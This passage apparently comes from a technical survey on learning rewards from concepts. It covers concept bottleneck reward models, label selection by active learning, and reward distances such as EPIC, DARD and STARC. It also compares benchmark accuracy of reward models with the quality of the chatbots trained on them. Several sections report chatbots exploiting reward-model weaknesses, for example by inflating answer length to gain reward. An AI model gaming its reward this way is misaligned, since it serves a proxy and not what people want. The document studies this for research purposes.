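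| Prompt | Weights (correctness, readability) | Difference in reward | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.24 − 0.14 = +0.10 | 52% |
| Thunder | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.40 | 40% |

For each concept, the labeller says which of two answers does better. This avoids asking for exact scores, which people have trouble giving. The paper defines the labels as binary, but in the experiment GPT-4o answered on a scale from 0 (the first answer is clearly better) to 1 (the second is clearly better).

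The model learns the concept scores and the weights together. Its loss has two equally weighted parts, one for errors in predicting the concept labels and one for errors in predicting which answer is preferred. ArmoRM and the robots in earlier sections instead learned their concepts first and then kept them fixed. Joint training lets the preferences change the concept scores, so a score can stop matching the concept it is named after if that improves the reward, which is one way leakage can arise.

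### Choosing which labels to buy

UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts with four answers each. Labelling ten concepts for just one pair of answers per prompt would take about 640,000 labels. The model therefore uses active learning, selecting combinations of an answer pair and a concept to label in each round. For example, it might request a label for which of two answers is more honest, but none for the other nine concepts. Laguna and colleagues compared four ways of selecting these combinations.

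Random selection gives every combination the same chance. Concept variance picks those where the difference between the two answers has the widest Gaussian.

The concept-weighted influence score also accounts for how much a concept affects the reward. It fixes the concept at a set value, measures how much the reward difference between the answers changes, and adds a tenth of the variance. If the set value is the same for both answers, the change is the concept's weight times the difference between the answers' values for that concept. For the pharmacist's question, this is 0.24 for correctness and 0.14 for readability, so with equal variances the method would request the correctness label.

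Expected information gain estimates how much a label would reduce the model's uncertainty. The method samples several versions of the model's prediction for the same label and calculates

information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose one sample gives a 90% chance that A is more honest and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction alone has only 0.47 bits. The gain is about 0.53 bits, because the samples disagree confidently and a label would show which is right. If both samples say 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. The answers may be equally honest, in which case a label would be little better than a coin toss. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order. Taken literally, this would favour the least informative labels.)

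Information gain can differ a lot from variance. Suppose the difference in safety between answers A and B has a mean of 6 and a variance of 4, so that typical samples are 4 and 8. The logistic function turns these into probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97%. How much safer A is remains uncertain, but the label is almost certain to favor A, so the gain is only about 0.01 bits. A concept with a mean difference of 0 and a variance of 1 has typical samples of −1 and 1, or probabilities of 27% and 73%. Its label would provide about 0.16 bits, even though its variance is only a quarter as large.

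### What the test showed

Laguna and colleagues trained on 70% of UltraFeedback, tested on 20%, and used five random seeds. Choosing labels by expected information gain improved concept accuracy fastest, followed by choosing them by influence score. Choosing by variance did little better or worse than choosing at random, perhaps because it selected labels that the model could already predict. The paper plots the accuracies as curves but doesn't give exact figures.

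Preference accuracy was similar for all four methods, so better concept scores didn't help the model predict which answer was preferred. The benefit of well-chosen labels is that people can interpret the reward more reliably. The experiment didn't include a single-score model, so it doesn't show whether using concepts reduces accuracy.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced Llama-2 7B with Llama-3 8B. The newer model's embeddings already correlated strongly with the ten concepts, and extra labels brought "little to no improvement". The researchers suspect that Llama-3 had seen UltraFeedback, which came out before Meta trained the model, and they chose Llama-2 for the main test to rule this out. Llama-3 may also represent concepts like honesty better because it is a stronger model. Either way, a developer building a reward model today would almost certainly use a newer model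 than these two, and may gain little from carefully choosing general labels like these. The method could still be useful for concepts that a language model hasn't seen people rate.

The larger problem is that "concept accuracy" measures agreement with GPT-4o, and another model might well have judged differently. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) found a related effect. It used language models to write texts with more or less of a concept, then used these texts to compute a numerical direction for that concept. Given identical instructions, different models wrote texts that led to different directions for the same concept. The paper recommends that researchers either report which model they used or average over several.

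Laguna and colleagues computed the preferences as a linear combination of the same ten concept labels, so these didn't come from people either. Nothing outside the ten concepts could affect which answer won, so a weighted sum of those concepts was certain to be the right kind of model. Real people might prefer an answer because it is funny or because it doesn't lecture them, and the ten concepts may not capture that, however they are combined. The test shows that the model can use fewer labels to recover a reward made from known concepts, but not that these ten concepts are enough to describe what people want.

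The paper attributes the instability in preference accuracy to noisy or biased feedback, citing research on human raters. But the preferences were computed, so any such noise must have come from GPT-4o's labels or from the training itself.

### Reward models from late 2025 and 2026

ArmoRM's lead over the single-score model, 89.0 to 83.6, was measured in 2024 on the first version of RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes RewardBench 2 as having 1,865 cases that cover factuality, focus, maths, precise instructions, safety and ties. Except in the cases with ties, a model has to pick the one good answer from four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. If a model's chance of beating each bad answer matched its old overall score, and its mistakes were independent, ArmoRM would get about 70% and the single-score model about 58%. Real mistakes aren't independent, and the new cases are harder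 by design, so the 2024 result can't settle which kind of model is more accurate on current tests.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison, although it measures agreement instead of accuracy. Its reward is a weighted sum of 89 rubric items drawn from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. When Gemma or Qwen scored the items, the reward agreed with leading neural reward models on questions about helpfulness and harm about as often as those models agreed with each other. Agreement was lower when OpenAI's GPT-OSS did the scoring, and lower on the other tests.

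Several newer methods avoid concept labels by looking for concepts inside a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks the network's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active for any answer, and traces the reward back to those. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) includes a baseline with a 32-unit bottleneck trained only on preferences. Like the concepts discovered in image models, these units have no names. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) instead starts with six known dimensions of preference and tests how well a reward model's internal state captures each of them.

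This research still uses human labels, but often takes them from existing datasets. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reuses HelpSteer2's ratings to define several targets, so that a model can learn to serve both users who want short, simple answers and users who want long, complex ones. This is possible because the raters scored each concept separately. If the dataset had recorded only which answer they preferred, it would have fixed one trade-off between the concepts for everyone.

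*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also trains reward models on people's written explanations of their choices. It describes an ideal judgement as a set of weighted quality dimensions, much like the two-step reward, but the dimensions and weights depend on both answers as well as the prompt. This is probably closer to how people compare things, since they often don't think about politeness until one of the answers is rude. The drawback is that an answer's reward can change depending on which answer it is compared with.

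*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects a simpler kind of explanation. People who compare two clips of an agent's movements also label the reason for their choice, much as people did for car trajectories in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. Raters of chatbot answers could also tick a reason, such as "more honest", when they choose an answer, which would provide a human concept label for little extra work.

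### Learning the weights from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also determine the reward weights for language models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, which compares example answers with the model's own answers on eight named features: helpfulness, harmlessness, length and five measures of topic. A classifier learns to tell the two sets of answers apart, and an answer earns more reward the more it looks like an example. As the language model improves, the classifier retrains on the model's newer answers, much as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm kept updating its weights.

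The reward also includes the square of every feature and the product of every pair, which makes 44 weights. This is harder to interpret than a plain weighted sum, but it still revealed a shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers trained the classifier once and then kept it fixed. Its weights on length were positive, and the language model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,480, while the examples averaged 532. When the classifier kept training, answers stayed near 648 tokens.

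A small Qwen model trained to imitate 4,000 example answers beat the original version in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Then applying PARED raised this to 85.8% when the classifier was updated during training, but lowered it to 58.1% when the classifier stayed fixed. Leaving length out of the features worked nearly as well, with 84.6% for the updated classifier and 83.7% for the fixed one. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the example answers in this experiment, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the comparisons.

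## How close does the learned reward come to the true one?

An experimenter who has specified the true reward can compare it with a learned one at three stages: the concept scores, the reward calculated from them, and the behaviour that the reward produces. These comparisons often give different results. A learned reward can be right about most paths and still produce one that carries the mug over the laptop. Errors in the reward can also have no practical effect, since weights twice their true size may not change the behaviour.

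| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error per concept | The true concept scores | Missing concepts and wrong weights |
| Representation alignment | The person's own concepts | Wrong weights |
| Weight error | The true weights for the same concepts | That some large errors are harmless |
| Error or correlation over states | The true reward | Errors in states outside the sample |
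| Preference accuracy | People's choices | How much each mistake costs |
| Regret | The true reward and a trained robot | Errors that would matter in another environment |
| Ratings by users | People who watch the robot | Errors they don't notice |

### Comparing concepts

The simplest concept test compares each learned score with an exact formula, as in the feature-trace experiments. It treats errors in all concepts alike, although some can change the reward much more than others. In the mug example, overestimating nearness by 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.2, while the same error in tilt lowers it by 0.1. The test also doesn't detect missing concepts, so a robot with perfect scores for nearness and tilt passes even if its owner cares about her notebook, which the robot has no concept of.

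Bobu and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that does count missing concepts, called representation alignment. In slightly simplified notation, it is

alignment = −min_F Σ ‖F φ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λk, summed over every situation s

Here φ_R(s) lists the robot's scores in situation s, φ_H(s) lists the person's, and k is the number of scores on the robot's list. F is a matrix that estimates each of the person's concepts as a weighted sum of the robot's scores, and the formula uses the best possible F. The first term therefore measures how much of what the person cares about is missing from the robot's scores. The second term penalises long lists, because irrelevant scores give the robot more chances to learn an accidental pattern. The designer chooses λ.

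This example uses paths A and B from the mug example and a third path, C, with a nearness of 0.5 and a tilt of 0.9. This C replaces the paths called C in earlier sections. Only B crosses the notebook. The robot's two scores reproduce the owner's nearness and tilt exactly, but the best weighted sum of them still leaves a squared error of 0.75 for the notebook. With λ at 0.1, the alignment is −0.75 − 0.2 = −0.95. If the owner teaches the robot about the notebook, the error disappears and the alignment rises to −0.3. Adding a fourth concept that she doesn't care about would lower it to −0.4.

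Three paths are far too few for a real test, though. Three scores per path can usually reproduce any pattern over three paths, so almost any third score, such as the distance to a fork, would also have brought the error to zero. The formula therefore sums over every situation, which an experimenter can only approximate with a large and varied sample.

F has to be linear because a sufficiently complicated function could extract the owner's concepts from raw camera pixels, and the robot would then need a huge number of labels to learn it. Naming the robot's features therefore makes no difference to the result. The unnamed numbers that a robot learns from similarity queries can be perfectly aligned even if each one mixes nearness with tilt, since F can separate the two. Bobu and colleagues also want people to be able to understand the representation, but the formula has no term for that. They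 argue that the robot could show people examples labelled with its translated concepts.

Their survey found few studies that measured anything like alignment, and none that used this exact formula. One of these studies, by Tucker and colleagues, found that representations trained with human task data and some additional training tasks were up to 60% better aligned than raw input.

### Comparing rewards and behaviour

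Alignment doesn't depend on the weights, so the next tests compare the rewards themselves. Suppose three robots score nearness and tilt perfectly but have learned different weights for them.

| | True weights (−2, −1) | Learned (−1, −2) | Learned (−1, 0) | Learned (−4, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | −1.7 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −3.4 |
| Reward of B | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Reward of C | −1.9 | −2.3 | −0.5 | −3.8 |
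| Weight error (distance from true weights) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Average squared error of the reward | 0 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 2.44 |
| Correlation with the true reward | 1 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Path the robot picks | B | A | B | B |
| Regret | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The first robot has the smallest reward error, and no other robot has a smaller weight error, yet it is the only one that loses any true reward. It picks A, which passes almost over the laptop, and loses 0.8 of the 1.0 that separates the best path from the worst. The robot with weights of −4 and −2 has the largest error on both measures but loses no true reward.

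The first two robots have the same preference accuracy, because each ranks one pair of paths incorrectly. The first ranks the second-best path above the best one, so it takes the second-best path. The second still takes the best path, because it only swaps two lower-ranked ones.

Weight error is even less informative when concepts overlap, as helpfulness and correctness did in HelpSteer2.

Regret seems to be the test that matters, since it measures what the owner loses. Researchers usually estimate it by training a robot on the learned reward and scoring its behaviour with the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that a good reward can fail if the training algorithm doesn't optimise it, while a bad one can pass if its errors happen not to matter in the test environment.

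The robot that ignores tilt shows how this second failure can happen. It has no regret as long as B is available. If a vase blocks B, the robot picks C over A and spills coffee, so its regret is 0.2, the full difference between the two remaining paths. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example with two rewards for a small grid with a cliff in one square. Both rewards lead to the same route if the floor isn't slippery, but if the agent can slip, one of them leads to a detour along the top row, away from the cliff.

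People can also rate the robot's behaviour, which doesn't require writing down the true reward. But ratings may not reflect real differences, such as the better paths a robot took when Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues made it cautious about corrections it couldn't explain.

### Why scale and shaping make no difference

Multiplying a reward by a positive number scales the total for every path by the same amount, so the best path stays the best. This is why weights of −4 and −2 are harmless. A difference in sign is far more serious than one in size. Weights of (0.002, 0.001) and (−0.002, −0.001) are very close together, but a robot with the first pair would seek out the laptop.

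Scale does matter for predicting how consistently people choose, but a robot that only needs to find the best path can ignore this.

The other harmless change is potential shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, s′ is the state it leads to, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Designers use shaping to give a robot more frequent feedback while it learns. Suppose the potential rises by 1 for every metre that the mug gets closer to its destination, and γ is 1. The robot gets a bonus when the mug moves closer and loses it when the mug moves away. Shaping therefore adds exactly 1 to the total reward for every path from a shelf to a desk one metre away, including paths with detours, so the ranking of the paths doesn't change.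 If γ is below 1 and the task never ends, the total added reward depends only on the starting state, which the robot can't choose.

A shaped reward can look very different from the original in a move-by-move comparison. This matters mainly for networks that score whole moves. A reward that depends only on the current state, such as a weighted sum of nearness and tilt, cannot include shaping, because shaping makes the reward depend on the next state too. But an experimenter may still want to compare such a reward with a network's.

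### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance between rewards that ignores both of these changes, called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. (A policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each state.) EPIC has two steps. The first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

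E means the average over random states S and S′ and a random action A. The formula starts with the reward for a move, adds the discounted average reward for moves out of the new state, and subtracts the average for moves out of the old one. The formula's last term removes any constant added to every reward.

The simplest check is a reward that consists of nothing but shaping. Suppose the mug can be far from its destination, with a potential of 0, or near it, with a potential of 1, and γ is 0.9. Moving from far to near then earns 0.9, moving from near to far earns −1, staying near earns −0.1, and staying far earns 0. The average is 0.45 for moves out of "far", −0.55 for moves out of "near", and −0.05 over all four. The standard version of the move from far to near is therefore

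0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.55) − 0.45 − 0.9 × (−0.05) = 0.9 − 0.495 − 0.45 + 0.045 = 0

The other three moves also come out at zero, so the shaping has vanished.

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a sample of moves and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the weights −4 and −2 would be at distance 0 from the true weights.

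A shortcut is to skip the first step and apply the second to the total rewards of whole paths. In the mug example, this puts the weights (−1, 0) at a distance of 0.35 and (−1, −2) at 0.48. Gleave and colleagues tried it as a baseline, but it is unreliable when the paths start in different places, because shaping then adds a different amount to each path's total. In a task where an agent moves along a line towards the centre, it put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart, while EPIC put them less than 0.001 apart.

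They also proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of a robot that acts perfectly on the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward for one move. K is at least 1 and grows if the best policies make moves that are rare in the sample. The bound is loose. If γ is 0.99 and K is 1, a distance of 0.1 allows a regret of 160‖R‖, which is more than the 100‖R‖ discounted total of an endless trajectory with rewards of size ‖R‖. But the bound does guarantee that regret approaches zero as the distance does, including in environments with different physics, as long as the sample covers the moves that matter there.

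### What EPIC found in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Several algorithms learned the reward from simulated feedback, and the researchers measured each learned reward's distance from the true one. They then trained new agents on each learned reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and measured the agents' returns (total true reward).

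| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance separated good rewards from bad ones very well, even in the maze the algorithms hadn't seen. In that maze, agents trained on two of the learned rewards did better than agents trained on the true reward, which shows that regret measured by rollouts also depends on how well training happens to go.

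The adversarial methods learn a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. Their policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the same rewards did very poorly. This is probably because the rewards were accurate only along the routes the original policies took. A researcher who looked only at the original policies would have accepted both rewards.

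EPIC can fail for the same reason. The researchers built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one everywhere except near a distant spot on the opposite side of the wall from the agent, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. When they sampled moves from an agent acting at random, Mirage was 0.02 from the true reward, closer than any of the learned rewards. With moves from an expert, the distance was almost zero. Neither agent visited the spot often enough for the difference to affect the distance much. With a mixture of expert and random moves, the distance rose to 0.40. Agents trained on Mirage failed, with a return of −30.4.

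### DARD and STARC

EPIC's random states create another difficulty. S and S′ are independent, so many of the moves it scores are impossible, such as a home robot teleporting across the room. A learned reward has never encountered anything like that and may give it an arbitrary score. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found that this can make EPIC ineffective for learned rewards. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of how the environment works:

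C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the robot could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Only the last term can still include an impossible move, from S′ to S″, and these two states are usually close together. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than the alternatives did.

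The two methods differ partly in purpose. Gleave and colleagues deliberately included impossible moves, because a move that is impossible in training may be possible where the robot is deployed. Wulfe and colleagues assume the physics will stay roughly the same, which is reasonable for a robot arm, and their method needs a model of that physics.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, including Gleave, criticised both methods in *STARC* (2023). They noted that two rewards can also differ in how they divide a reward among the possible outcomes of one action, which EPIC and DARD don't allow for. Suppose that letting go of the mug leaves it on the left or right coaster with equal probability. A reward of 1 for the left coaster and 0 for the right has the same average as 0.5 for both, so the robot has no reason to act differently.

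STARC distances do. One version first replaces the reward for each action with

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where the average is over the states S′ that the action can lead to, and V(s) is the total reward a fixed policy would earn from state s onwards. The fixed policy can be anything, such as acting at random. The method then divides the result by its overall size to remove the scale and measures how far apart the two rewards are.

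Two theorems connect this distance to regret. Suppose the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. The true reward lost by switching from π₁ to π₂ is then at most

U × (best possible true total − worst possible true total) × distance

for some constant U. This covers any change of policy that the learned reward favours, whereas EPIC's bound compares only the best policies. That is useful because real training usually stops before it reaches the best policy. The second theorem gives a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant L: for any two rewards, some such switch loses at least that much. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case regret. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

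Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on regret when regret is measured relative to the range of total rewards that policies can achieve. Its bound uses ‖R‖, which can be very large even when the robot's actions barely change its total reward. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can give a lower bound for every environment, because in some environments the robot's actions have no effect and regret is always zero. STARC gets its lower bound by measuring the distance for one specific environment. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

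In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above, a modest improvement. Estimating the distance is harder in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a similar but imperfect reward, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite. This order is correct, so a researcher could use the estimates to rank several rewards, but could learn little from a single estimate about whether a reward is good enough.

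The basic approach hasn't changed since then. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) again treats invariance to shaping as crucial for any direct comparison.

### Rewards built on traced concepts

The most direct evidence on whether teaching concepts brings the reward closer to the true one comes from Bobu and colleagues (2022). On a Jaco arm, they compared rewards built on traced concepts with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the reward from demonstrations alone. They used three tests:

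- **Reward error.** They rescaled each reward to run from 0 to 1 over 10,000 states, which removes differences of scale, and calculated the average squared difference from the true reward.
- **Behaviour.** They planned the best paths under the learned reward for 100 random pairs of start and goal, then scored those paths with the true reward.
- **Probability of good paths.** They took the 100 best paths under the true reward and calculated how likely a noisily rational person with the learned reward would be to choose them.

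In the easier experiments, the robot started with two concepts and an expert taught it a third. The true reward did not depend on one of the original two, so the robot also had to learn not to use it. The network was given the same two concepts and more data, since its demonstrations averaged 61 states each, compared with 31 for the traces.

The reward with the traced concept was more accurate than the network's at every amount of data, and it improved with more traces. The network did not consistently improve with more demonstrations, and its accuracy depended heavily on which ones it received. The traced concept also led to significantly better paths and made the best paths more probable.

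The researchers then replaced the expert's concepts with those the 12 novices had taught in the simulator. An expert still supplied the corrections that set the weights, and the network still learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. Even so, the rewards built on the novices' concepts were significantly more accurate than the network's.

The harder experiments started without concepts. The true reward depended on height above the table alone, on height and the laptop equally, or on both of these and nearness to a person. The concept-based method used up to ten traces per concept and one to three demonstrations, while the network got up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations.

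| Concepts taught | Teacher | Reward error | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missing concept | Expert | Significantly lower | Significantly better |
| One missing concept | Novices | Significantly lower | Not tested |
| All concepts | Expert | Significantly lower | No significant difference overall |
| All concepts | Novices | No significant difference | Not tested |

With an expert teaching all the concepts, the reward error was lower overall, but the network also learned the height reward well once it had enough demonstrations. This simple task probably explains why behaviour didn't differ significantly across all three. When the researchers left it out, the remaining two tasks did show a significant advantage for traced concepts. They only ran this second analysis after the first had found nothing, so it is weaker evidence. (They report p = 0.0097, but the test statistic they give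 corresponds to about 0.017.)

When novices taught all the concepts, the advantage disappeared, apparently because errors that hardly mattered in one concept added up over several. Bobu and colleagues caution against relying heavily on this result, because the novices had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse while the network learned from an expert on a real one. The objection is reasonable, but home robot owners are novices too, and the study offers no evidence that novices would do better with a real arm. In their 2024 survey, Bobu and colleagues report that the error was about a third of the network's with good concepts and about equal to it with noisy ones.

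Traces help because each one is about only one concept, while a demonstration mixes information about what matters with information about how much it matters, as Bobu and colleagues point out. Traces also pass through states that no good demonstration would include. An owner who carries the mug carefully never shows the robot a position directly above the laptop, but her nearness traces begin there.

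All of these tests favoured concepts in one respect, because the true reward was always a weighted sum of concepts that the robot knew or that someone taught it. They show that teaching concepts helps when the list of concepts is complete. If the true reward had included the notebook, the concept-based reward could not have represented it, whereas a network trained on raw input could have learned part of it from demonstrations.

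### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The test results conflict most seriously when a reward predicts people's choices well but produces bad behaviour. This can happen through causal confusion, where the reward depends on something that is only correlated with what people want.

Suppose that in all the clips the owner compares, the robot moves slowly whenever it keeps away from the laptop, because its planner slows down on curved paths. A reward for moving slowly then orders every pair correctly, and does the same on the test set because the test clips come from the same planner. But a robot trained on that reward has no reason to avoid the laptop, so it will move slowly straight over it or not move at all.

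More test clips of the same kind wouldn't expose the error. Skalse and colleagues explain that a test set can only show that a reward is accurate for the kind of data it contains, and optimising the reward necessarily takes the robot away from that data. In the maze experiments, for example, the adversarial rewards worked along familiar routes and failed everywhere else.

Teaching each concept separately makes this kind of confusion less likely, as long as the examples don't repeat the coincidence. If the owner's traces for nearness include both fast and slow movements, the network can't use speed as a substitute for nearness. The robot can still learn the wrong weights, as in the earlier example where a single choice of B over A taught it to reward tilt. But speed can receive a weight only if it is on the list of concepts, and the owner could then see that weight.

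A mediocre reward can also lead to good behaviour, as with the rewards that Tian, Xu and colleagues learned from ranked videos. Laguna and colleagues found that better concept scores don't always improve preference accuracy.

### Benchmark accuracy and trained chatbots

Chatbot developers would like to choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench, because training a language model with every available reward model would be expensive. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have checked whether the most accurate reward model also produces the best chatbot. They mostly tested reward models that don't use concepts, but the same question applies to those that do.

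The answer depends on how the developer uses the reward model. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models' benchmark scores with their results on other tasks and found that the scores predicted best-of-N performance very well. This makes sense because the benchmark tests almost the same skill, picking the best of several answers.

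Training is less predictable. *RewardBench 2* found that results also depend on whether the reward model and the chatbot come from the same family of models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found RewardBench a useful guide on the whole, but a higher score didn't necessarily lead to a better chatbot. How easily the chatbot could exploit the reward model's weaknesses mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the chatbot tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

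*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found an even worse mismatch. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with how much the trained language model improved, so choosing the reward model with the best score could be worse than choosing at random. Accuracy on prompts from the training data was a much better guide. This fits the mug example, where mistakes about paths the robot would never take cost nothing. (The study needed a true reward to measure improvement, and mostly used ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 concepts, in that role.)

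A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge. Their accuracy in picking the right answer was only weakly related to the quality of the chatbots trained with them. A stricter score that also required sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with chatbot quality on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. This suggests that checking concept scores as well as final choices might help identify good concept-based rewards, though the study did not test this.

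Which reward model produces the better chatbot can even depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), chatbots trained with a specially trained judge as the reward model reached higher peak scores than those trained with an off-the-shelf judge. But when both judges reasoned before answering, the chatbot with the trained judge peaked at 803 on an Elo scale and then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the chatbot with the off-the-shelf judge. The study also found that the judge with the highest accuracy on fixed examples isn't necessarily the best one to train with.

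Some of this disagreement would remain even if the reward model ordered all answers correctly. *RewardBench 2* cites a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that training also depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary across a chatbot's answers to the same prompt. A model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 orders them the same way as one that scores them 1, 5 and 9, but it gives the chatbot a much weaker training signal. EPIC would treat the two sets of scores as equivalent. It ignores scale on the assumption that training finds the best policy for the reward alone, but chatbot training stops early and includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Doubling the reward halves the relative weight of that penalty.

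### When nobody knows the true reward

Outside experiments, the owner has never written down her true reward, so nobody can calculate the weight error, the EPIC distance or the regret.

She can still make more preference comparisons, and the robot can check how many of her choices its reward predicts. But even the true reward wouldn't predict all of them, because she is inconsistent. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, she chooses B over A 69% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 55%.

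| Reward | Share of the owner's choices it predicts |
|---|---|
| True weights (−2, −1) | 66% |
| Learned weights (−1, 0) | 62% |
| Learned weights (−1, −2) | 53% |

An accuracy of 62% is close to the best that any reward could achieve here. It would take many comparisons to tell the first two rewards apart, because even with 100, the standard error is about five percentage points, which is larger than the difference between their accuracies. She could answer the same question several times to measure her consistency, which limits how accurate any reward can be, and the robot could then compare its accuracy with that limit.

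Gleave and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's creators train a stand-in reward on a large set of human data and compare rewards learned with less effort against it. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward, a reward that is 0.2 from the stand-in is at most 0.3 from the true one. Establishing the 0.1 bound is difficult because it again requires evidence about the true reward.

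They also suggest training several rewards with different methods or data and grouping the ones that are close together. A large group is more likely to be right because several methods produced similar rewards. Gaebler and colleagues do something similar when they compare their rubric-based reward with leading neural reward models. But agreement is weaker evidence when the rewards share a source of error. For example, ten reward models trained on labels from the same language model could all be wrong about honesty in the same way.

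Finally, the owner can watch what the robot does. Wulfe and colleagues warn that trying out untested policies is often too dangerous in areas such as driving and medicine, but a home robot can show its planned path in a simulator first. It should simulate situations where the rewards that still fit her answers would lead to different paths. If the robot can't tell whether she minds tilt, it could block path B in the simulator and show her C, the path it would take instead. Her reaction would show whether she minds tilt, without risking any real coffee.

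## Do the concept scores mean what their names say?

A concept score can be accurate by every ordinary measure and still contain information unrelated to its name. Researchers call it leakage when that information influences the reward. Someone who reads the weights of a leaky reward can be badly wrong about which behaviour it favours.

### How a "polite" score can reward length

Suppose a chatbot's reward includes a concept called "polite", scored from 0 to 1. Two answers are equally polite, but the long one scores 0.81 and the short one 0.79. If any score above 0.5 counts as polite, both answers are classified correctly.

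People compare many pairs like this and choose the longer answer 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that rate corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The two answers have the same concept scores except for "polite", which is 0.02 higher for the longer answer, so fitting the preferences gives politeness a weight of 50. A developer who sees this weight will expect training to make the chatbot more polite, when it will actually make its answers longer.

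Rude answers in the data would keep the weight low, because a weight of 50 would also make the gap between rude and polite answers far too large. When the scores and weights are trained together, the network can instead move the two scores apart, to 0.95 and 0.60. Both answers still count as polite, and a weight of about 3 is then enough.

Even a small weight on length can do harm once a chatbot trains on the reward, because the longer of two otherwise equal answers always scores slightly higher. The problem resembles causal confusion, except that the coincidental correlation is hidden inside a score whose name makes it seem trustworthy.

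### The first demonstrations

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train a concept bottleneck. In independent training, the second step learns from the correct concept labels. In sequential training, as with ArmoRM and traced concepts, it learns from the scores of an already trained concept function. In joint training, as with the Concept Bottleneck Reward Model, both steps learn together.

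In 2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested all three on the knee x-rays by cutting the bottleneck from ten concepts to one. A single concept gives little information about how severe a patient's arthritis is, so the error should have risen sharply.

| What the second step receives | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
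| Scores, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
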